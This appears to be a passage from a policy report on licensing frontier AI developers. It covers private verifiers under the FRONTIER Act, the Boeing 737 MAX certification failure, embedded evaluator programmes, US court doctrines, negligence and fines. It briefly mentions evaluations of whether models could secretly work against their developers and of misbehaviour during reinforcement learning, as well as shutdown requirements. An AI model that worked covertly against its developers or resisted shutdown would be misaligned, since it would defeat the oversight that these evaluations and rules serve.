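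The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier misled officials in its plan, departed from the plan in a way that materially impaired its work, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame.

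If a verifier passes a model in March and realises in May that its test was faulty, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. That report may provide the evidence for revoking its licence. The under secretary should be able to treat a prompt admission more leniently, since a regulator wants verifiers to look for their own mistakes.

Officials may also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence when there are few verifiers. If only three exist, removing one could leave several developers without an assessor. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. Congress would learn of a shortage from these reports, but they would not give the regulator a replacement verifier.

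### When the verifier writes part of the standard

Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and metrics when applying for a license, so it partly writes the standard that it later applies. Suppose two verifiers test whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen, and one gives 50 volunteers a day with the model while the other gives 200 volunteers two weeks. If most people need several days to benefit from the model's help, the model could pass the first test and fail the second.

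The under secretary might reasonably license both verifiers, since the bill requires adequate plans but not identical ones. Each developer could then hire the verifier with the shorter study. The bill also does not expressly require anyone to publish the plans. An agency's own standard would go through public comment, but a similar choice made in a licence application might not.

This approach draws on an idea called regulatory markets. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed it in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The government would set the outcomes these regulators had to achieve, and they would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve them. It would also supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

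Private regulation suits an activity with frequent, measurable accidents. A government could tell private regulators of self-driving cars to keep deaths below a set number per billion kilometres, and compare their records after a year. A private regulator that attracted customers by being lenient would soon have a worse record.

AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge verifiers by their clients' safety records. If a lenient verifier's clients together had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 74% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. For most of that time, the lenient verifier would look as good as a strict one, and cheaper. Officials would have to inspect its methods, which takes much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

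Hadfield and Clark's proposal also depends on the government setting a clear outcome. The FRONTIER Act instead requires verifiers to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the under secretary set measured limits for each danger and a minimum test for each limit, verifiers could still compete by finding dangers the minimum test missed, but not by changing what counts as a pass.

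### State approaches in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. The audit should catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run. New York's and California's disclosure laws leave that job mostly to officials and watchdogs. But an audit would not show whether the developer's safety framework was strong enough.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with AI assessors. The 2025 text of SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies, based on plans they submitted, to certify AI models. It also gave developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar application process, but it makes assessment compulsory for very large developers and gives the legal protection to the verifiers.

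The 2025 text of AB 1405 required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits mandated by state law. The agency would publish information about the auditors and accept complaints of misconduct, and the bill included rules on conflicts of interest. Enrolment lets the public see who the auditors are, but it does not necessarily mean that the agency has approved their methods. The final texts of both California measures may differ from the 2025 versions.

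Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury. They would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, so they could not recover damages for carelessness alone. ARI accepts limited legal protection for verifiers while government examiners do the same work, because the public does not then depend on the verifier. It would reduce that protection once officials relied mainly on the private examination.

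### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose both its compliance auditor and its verifier. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the audit's results, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to the under secretary.

A ban on payment by results stops the crudest abuse, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but it does not remove the pressure to win next year's contract. Suppose a verifier's only income is $10 million a year from each of three developers. It would receive its full fee for a critical report, but would lose a third of its income if the developer then hired another verifier.

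A verifier can face pressure even when it charges nothing. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but that companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. METR has no fee to lose if a company is unhappy, but it could lose the access it needs for its work.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

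American aircraft regulation shows how private assessment can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because it could not hire enough engineers to do it all itself. From 2009 it delegated work to a unit inside Boeing. Boeing selected and paid the unit's members, who were supposed to represent the FAA when checking the company's designs. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them.

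Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly activated it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

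After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee's majority staff concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the delegation system created conflicts of interest and that the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds, but one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

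The committee also published a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the FAA representatives at Boeing who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Officials also missed a crucial change Boeing made during development, which let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. When the FAA made its early decisions about which work to delegate, the software looked far less dangerous.

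In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA a role in approving the individuals at manufacturers who act on the agency's behalf, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

The FRONTIER Act avoids one of the problems at Boeing, because its verifiers would work for separate organisations. They would send their reports straight to officials, but the developer would still choose and pay them. A developer could also change a model after an assessment, as Boeing changed MCAS. The verifier would have a duty to file a supplemental report, but this would help only if the verifier learned of the change. The regulator should therefore make developers notify verifiers before any substantial modification.

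Officials would also find it harder to check the work of AI verifiers. The FAA could compare Boeing's work with decades of detailed standards and accident investigations. If an AI verifier used its own benchmarks, officials would have much less to compare its work with.

### Government assignment and a gradual handover

If the government assigned a verifier to each developer, verifiers could not win business by being lenient. But officials could favour a friendly company by assigning it a lenient verifier, or punish a critic by assigning it a hostile one. Choosing verifiers at random from a list of qualified candidates would limit this.

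ARI's blueprint combines assignment with a gradual handover, separately for each of its five areas of risk:

- **Phase one:** government examiners conduct every examination.
- **Phase two:** both the government and a private verifier chosen by the developer examine each area.
- **Phase three:** a verifier chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government examine each area.

An area moves to the next phase only after the regulator certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers exist. Even in phase three, the government conducts some of the examinations so that its staff keep their skills and can repeat a verifier's work. The handover to verifiers applies only to compliance checks.

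Using two verifiers makes leniency easier to detect. If the verifier the developer chose finds no problems in cybersecurity tests and the assigned verifier finds six, officials will look into the difference and may investigate the company. Using two verifiers costs more, and it fails if both miss the same problems, which is likely if they use similar tests. Officials could reduce that risk by requiring them to use different methods.

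ARI would limit the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer. If the cap were 25%, a verifier with no other income would need at least four developers as clients. That could be hard in a market with only about six large developers, especially if verifiers also had to rotate. ARI therefore wants the cap to reflect the size of the market.

ARI's design would be slower to start, because the government must hire examiners before the system can work at all. The FRONTIER Act could start with existing private organisations, but it too needs some government experts from the beginning, because a verifier can begin only after the under secretary judges its plan. ARI's approach is safer because officials would learn to examine developers before deciding which private firms were good at it.

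### Embedded evaluators

Developers have started a voluntary version of resident inspection. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. The arrangements announced since differ widely.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

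Anthropic has also given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customers' data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. So far, Anthropic has given no other evaluator this level of access, and evaluators on the lowest tier need permission to publish.

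OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work.

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
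| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will work on site. thezvi welcomes all four projects but argues that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. If he is right about the projects, the November programme offers little evidence about compliance audits.

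Access is the other main complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives employees who want to report a manager good reason not to contact the team.

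OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Its terms with Apollo include some protection for honest reporting. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. When Apollo learns something from an employee, it needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

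These terms improve on the pilot that METR and Redwood carried out in July and August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Companies can legitimately place some restrictions on evaluators, who could take trade secrets to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would allow confidentiality rules to protect those secrets, but would require developers to give verifiers access to the staff and records reasonably needed for the assessment. A verifier could demand relevant Slack messages, and a developer that refused would risk a penalty. Under the voluntary programmes, a developer can refuse such a request and decline to renew the project.

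## What courts decide

A developer that disagrees with a verifier or a regulator can usually take the dispute to court. Under a licensing regime, courts would decide whether a safety standard is lawful, whether officials may refuse or suspend a licence, and whether a developer has to pay a penalty. After an accident, they would also hear negligence claims, in which victims argue that the developer was careless. The verdicts would help define how careful developers have to be.

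The Supreme Court has recently settled many general legal questions about what agencies may do. It has not applied these rulings to a law on frontier models, so any account of their effect on AI is a prediction.

### Challenges to a standard

A company that has to follow a rule can nearly always challenge it in court. It might argue that the agency went beyond what the statute allows, ignored public comments or gave poor reasons. If the judge agrees, the agency usually has to rewrite the rule.

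Challenging a rule for being too weak is harder than challenging it for being too strict. Federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, and a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe may not be enough. Judges will therefore probably hear more complaints that AI standards are too strict than that they are too weak.

Courts can still restrain an agency that wants to weaken a standard. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had decided that automatic belts would do little good, but had not explained why they didn't require airbags alone. An AI regulator that dropped a flawed test would likewise have to explain why it had not replaced the test with a better one.

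A judge can also order an agency to do what a statute requires, without dictating the result. If the under secretary missed the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for issuing rules, an organisation waiting to apply for a verifier's licence could ask a court to order the office to issue them.

### Ambiguous statutes after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge disagreed with it. This rule was called Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether officials could make herring boat owners pay up to $710 a day for observers to monitor their catch when the fisheries statute did not clearly allow it.

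The Court held that judges must work out the best reading of a statute themselves. They can consider the agency's view, especially if it is long-standing and draws on technical knowledge, but they don't have to follow it.

Congress can still give agencies discretion by telling them to define a term or by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sound reasons. Judges also still defer to agencies on policy and facts.

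All of these issues would arise under the FRONTIER Act's test for the largest developers, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk.

| Possible dispute | Kind of question | What a judge would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the "anticipated benefits" include the developer's profits? | Meaning of the statute | Decide it without deferring to the under secretary |
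| Should a study of amateurs last a day or two weeks? | Policy choice left to the under secretary | Check that the choice is within the bill's limits and well explained |
| Is the chance of an outbreak 1% or 5%? | Finding of fact | Accept an estimate that the evidence reasonably supports |

Whether a developer's profits count as benefits could decide whether its model passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion of benefits, including $15 billion of profit for its developer, and has a 3% chance of causing a $1 trillion outbreak. The expected loss is $30 billion, so the model passes if the profits count and fails if they don't. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would make the final decision on whether they count.

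The ruling also limits how far the under secretary could improve the test. For example, the office might declare that a model with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A judge would probably find that this contradicts the bill's definition, which compares risk with benefits. The office might have lost under Chevron too, since the definition is fairly clear on this point. Congress could solve this by expressly authorising the under secretary to set maximum risks.

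### Delegation to an agency

The Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, and Congress may not hand that power to others. But Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits on the agency's authority.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC decides what share of their revenue telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, which was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022. The challengers wanted a numerical cap in the statute. The majority thought Congress had set enough of a limit by telling the FCC to collect "sufficient" money, because that word prevents the agency from collecting less or more than the subsidies require.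 The statute also describes who should benefit and what kinds of service the fund can support.

The FRONTIER Act's phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would probably pass this test as well, because the Act states a policy, defines catastrophic risk and limits the duty to very large developers. The Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much to an agency since 1935. In 2001 it upheld a hardly more precise instruction to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health".

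The best argument against the phrase is that it requires officials to weigh benefits against deaths without a common unit. The FCC can add up the cost of its subsidies, but no similar calculation shows when a model's benefits outweigh an outbreak. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* says that Congress's standards must let courts and the public tell whether an agency has obeyed the law. The law firm adds that how much discretion Congress may give an agency depends on how much power the agency receives. A challenger would stress the office's power over a major industry.

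The Court may not feel much need to tighten its test. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that two other changes already address the justices' worries about delegation: the end of Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before making a decision of vast economic or political significance.

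That doctrine is a greater threat to a licensing system that officials build from old laws, as the Commerce Department started to do with export controls in June 2026. A new statute that plainly required licences for frontier models would give them the clear permission.

### Delegation to private verifiers

Courts are stricter about laws that give power to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them.

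The telecommunications fund also relies on a private company to estimate how much money the fund will need. The U.S. Supreme Court found this lawful because the FCC makes the final decision, even if it rarely changes the company's figures.

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would propose its own metrics, but it could not get a licence until the under secretary had found every part of its plan adequate. This arrangement looks much like the coal boards of 1940. Approving every plan with little review would be bad policy but probably not unconstitutional.

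The legal risk is greater after the verifier has its licence. Suppose the verifier later introduces a harder pathogen test, and a developer fails it. If the developer has to follow the verifier's instructions, and no official has approved the new test, a private body has changed the developer's legal duties. The under secretary's rules could prevent this by requiring an official to approve significant changes and make the final decision on any compulsory correction.

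A statute that adopts "the most recent version" of a private standard has the same weakness. Developers' own frameworks are less of a problem, since each binds only the company that wrote it.

### Review of refusals and suspensions

A developer that is refused a licence could ask a judge to review the decision. The judge would usually ask whether the refusal was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which can mean that officials ignored important evidence or treated similar companies differently without a good reason. The judge would not retest the model. A developer that wins normally gets a new decision, which may be another refusal.

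Published standards make this kind of review much more useful. If the published limit allows a model to help at most 5 amateurs in 100, and tests show that it helps 3, officials need another reason to refuse a license. Without a published limit, a judge has little to compare their decision with.

The FRONTIER Act has its own procedure for emergency orders that restrict a model. The U.S. House text lets the Commerce Secretary start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, so the decision is due within 40 days of the developer receiving the order. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but can choose the hearing officer.

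The developer cannot challenge the order in court on ordinary grounds until the Secretary makes it final. If that happens on 10 April, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days. The order normally stays in force during the case.

The Secretary could also let the provisional order lapse on 15 April without issuing a final one, and then no court could review it on ordinary grounds. The bill preserves claims that the emergency powers themselves are unconstitutional, but a developer who disputed the evidence would have no remedy in court. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, so a suspension of that length could easily go unreviewed. Congress could fix this by letting a judge rule on a provisional order after it has ended.

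In another respect, the bill gives developers more protection than they have now. If officials used a different law, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could sue to block the restriction.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from imposing fines for securities fraud in its in-house proceedings. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the type of penalty mattered most. A fine punishes wrongdoing, and historically courts with juries handled such penalties. Securities fraud also closely resembles ordinary fraud, which people could sue over long before the SEC existed.

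An exception for "public rights" covers areas such as immigration and tax collection, and the Court has also applied it to some duties that Congress created. If an AI regulator fined a developer in-house for misleading the public about a model, the case would closely resemble *Jarkesy*. A fine for missing a 72-hour reporting deadline might fall within the exception, because the duty has no older equivalent. But the Court has warned judges to use the exception carefully, so a regulator could not rely on it.

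The Court gave agencies another option on 4 June 2026, when it held 8 to 1 in *FCC v. AT&T* that the FCC could fine carriers without a jury because its orders do not bind anyone to pay. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) describes the orders as merely statements of the FCC's views.

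If a carrier refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case again, before a jury if the carrier wants one. In the meantime, the unpaid fine earns no interest, and the FCC cannot use it against the carrier in other proceedings.

That last protection would be awkward for a licensing authority, which would want to consider a developer's past conduct before renewing its licence. If the authority could refuse renewal because of an unpaid fine, the developer would effectively have to pay, and a court might require a jury trial first. The authority could probably still consider the breach itself if the developer could contest the evidence again, but the Court has not decided this.

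The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by leaving fines to the courts. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, has to sue to collect one. The developer could probably demand a jury to decide whether it broke the law, and under a 1987 ruling the judge could then set the amount. If the developer were accused of disobeying a final emergency order, the jury could not consider whether the order had been justified.

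The drawback of relying on the Justice Department to sue is that it may decline, even when a regulator has found a violation. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring its own cases. Congress could also let companies choose between a jury trial and a cheaper hearing within the agency.

*Jarkesy* dealt with fines and did not require a jury for every sanction. An order to stop using a dangerous model is closer to an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury.

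### The president's control of regulators

Congress used to shield some regulators from political pressure by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that this protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who use it.

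The decision concerned one agency, but its reasoning probably applies to dozens of others, including FERC, which approves electricity standards. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

A new AI agency would probably fall under *Slaughter* because it would write binding rules, decide cases and perhaps sue companies, all of which the Court treats as executive powers. Copying the Federal Reserve's structure would probably not exempt the agency, because it would lack the Federal Reserve's history.

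The FRONTIER Act's under secretary raises a slightly different issue, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official. The Supreme Court has not decided how far Congress can still restrict the removal of officials below the head of a department. Even its older rulings mainly allowed such restrictions for officials who had limited duties and did not make policy, while the under secretary would write national rules.

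Under these rulings, Congress probably cannot give the final say on standards to anyone the president cannot dismiss. The president cannot dismiss a private standards committee, but the committee cannot have the final say, and the president can probably dismiss a government official who has it.

Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, or set voting rules for a commission. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to weaken a standard. The president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. But the president could dismiss both minority members and leave their seats empty. The remaining three could then weaken the standard by voting together if the law required four-fifths of the members in office, but not if it required four votes regardless of vacancies.

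The four-vote requirement should apply only to weakening standards. If it also applied to strengthening them, the president could remove two members to stop the commission from responding to a new danger.

### The free-speech objection

Developers may argue that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. Courts applying the First Amendment are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publishing.

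The argument that AI licensing restricts protected speech has some support. Programmers use code to explain ideas to each other, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A chatbot's answers are also text that its developer has shaped and its users want to read.

The argument for allowing a licence is that it regulates what a model can do and how dangerous it is, not the ideas it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting code that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The judges agreed that code could be speech but found that the order targeted what the code did. This reasoning fits a model's weights even better than ordinary code, because people cannot read billions of numbers as a message.

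The argument that licensing regulates conduct rather than speech is most convincing for AI agents that act, because breaking into a hospital's computers, for example, is not expression. It is less convincing when the danger is the text itself. Officials who refuse to license a model because it can produce instructions for making a pathogen are judging the content of its output, and they would probably have to show that the restriction is narrow and serves a very important purpose.

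Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important enough goal to justify some restrictions on speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would help show that a restriction is narrow, because the definition excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere.

A licence that depended on a model's political answers, as registration partly does in China, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The licensing procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court and the court to decide promptly. If judges treated a model's release as speech, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be hard to defend, because a developer could wait 45 days without ordinary court review.

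The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights or answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

### Harmonised standards in EU courts

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a standard written by a private committee can be part of EU law. In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for this rock because the standard was part of EU law. The standard was voluntary, but the European Commission had requested it and published its reference, and following it had legal consequences.

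The Court also held that the presumption of compliance did not settle the builder's contract claim, so an Irish judge still had to decide under Irish law whether the rock was fit for its purpose. By the same reasoning, a company that buys faulty recruitment software could probably sue the provider for breach of contract even if the provider follows EN 18286, the EU's standard for quality management in AI.

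*Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024) concerned two nonprofits' request to the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Court ordered disclosure because the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. It did not decide whether such standards can have copyright protection.

Neither ruling covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is already free to read, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, so judges may treat it as guidance on the Act rather than as law.

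The EU has no equivalent of the *Jarkesy* rule. The Commission itself can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Negligence claims

Courts can also create safety standards without any regulator, by deciding that a company should have taken more care. Suppose a regulation requires a developer to test whether its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and the developer skips the test. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues. In most American states, they would have to prove four things:

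1. **Duty.** The developer owed people like the patient reasonable care. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, although they are more willing if the crime was foreseeable.
2. **Breach.** The developer was less careful than a reasonable company would have been.
3. **Cause.** The patient would probably have lived if the developer had run the test, and the link between the two is close enough for the law. If the test would have led to a filter that stops only 30% of such attacks, the family will probably lose.
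4. **Damage.** The patient suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

A safety standard matters mainly at the second step, and its effect depends on who wrote it.

| What the developer did | Usual effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Broke a binding rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Proves breach in many states unless the developer has a good excuse; is only evidence of breach in others |
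| Broke a private standard or its own framework | Evidence of carelessness, which a jury can reject |
| Followed a binding rule | Evidence of care, but not a complete defence unless a law makes it one |
| Did what other developers do | Evidence of care, but the whole industry may be careless |

The best-known case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer could likewise be held liable even if it ran the same tests as its competitors.

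Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Negligence law can require more than the FRONTIER Act does. A model can pass the Act's test without a $1 million safeguard that would reduce expected losses by $5 billion, but a jury would very likely find the developer careless for leaving that safeguard out.

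Whether a licence protects a developer from injury claims under state law depends on the statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court rejected a patient's claim over a medical device that the FDA had approved, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later it allowed a claim over a drug with an FDA-approved label, because no such provision applied.

The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, and ordinary negligence law seems to fit that description. A developer might still object if a jury found it careless for not hiring an outside auditor, since the bill stops states from imposing new audit duties. Courts would have few chances to develop standards for the verifiers themselves, because victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct, and a verifier that followed the bill and the under secretary's rules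 could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of it.

Negligence cases also set standards slowly, because someone must first be harmed and a trial can take years. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) attributes much of the support for licensing to the fear that liability would come too late.

After a catastrophe, victims might not be able to collect full damages. If an outbreak did $1 trillion of harm and the developer had $50 billion in assets and insurance, victims who won in court would together recover at most 5 cents on the dollar. The developer's shareholders would normally lose no more than their investment.

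This also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the outbreak. If the outbreak has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. The developer would therefore expect to lose money by spending $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected harm.

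A licensing authority could require developers to buy insurance, as the United States does for nuclear reactors. Reactor operators must carry their own insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion, which would cover 1.6% of the $1 trillion loss from the outbreak.

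## Fines and criminal penalties

Courts award damages only after someone has suffered harm. A fine can punish a developer even if nobody was hurt, for example when it skips a test or conceals a failure. To deter a company that cares mainly about profit, the fine has to exceed what the company gains from the breach.

### Penalties in current laws and bills

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on its severity, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). New York's RAISE Act also sets a limit of $1 million for a first violation, but allows up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 has the same limits as New York's.

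The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set the largest daily fines. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July.

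The amounts in the table are maximums unless it says otherwise.

| Law or bill | Breach | Penalty | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Missing or misleading documents, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general sues |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general sues |
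| New York RAISE Act | Operating without a filed disclosure statement | Fixed at $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges | State office, after a hearing |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Violations of the act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
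| FRONTIER Act, bill | Breaking reporting, audit or verification duties | $1 million per violation per day | US or participating state attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Operating without a filed disclosure statement | Fixed at $10,000 a day | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US attorney general sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Wilfully defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both | Federal prosecutors |
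| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Breaking shutdown or reporting duties | $2 million a day | Homeland Security, after a hearing |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Breaking the emergency-order section | $20 million a day | The same |

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with turnover of €100 million could pay up to 15% of it, while one with €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives it misleading information or refuses it access to a model.

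The U.S. Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine rather than a maximum. A company that releases an advanced AI system without complying with the bill would pay at least $1 million a day. A judge could impose a larger fine but could not waive it for a trivial breach.

### Breaches that escape a serious fine

The California Legislature's analysis explains that SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. However, the bill's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory with revenue of $400 million could conceal a fatal loss of control without risking one of these fines. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by applying its reporting fines to every frontier developer.

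The federal bill, however, is lenient about registration. A large developer that ran a frontier model for a year without filing its disclosure statement would owe $3.65 million. In New York it would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the programme's costs. The US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which would worry the developer more than either fine.

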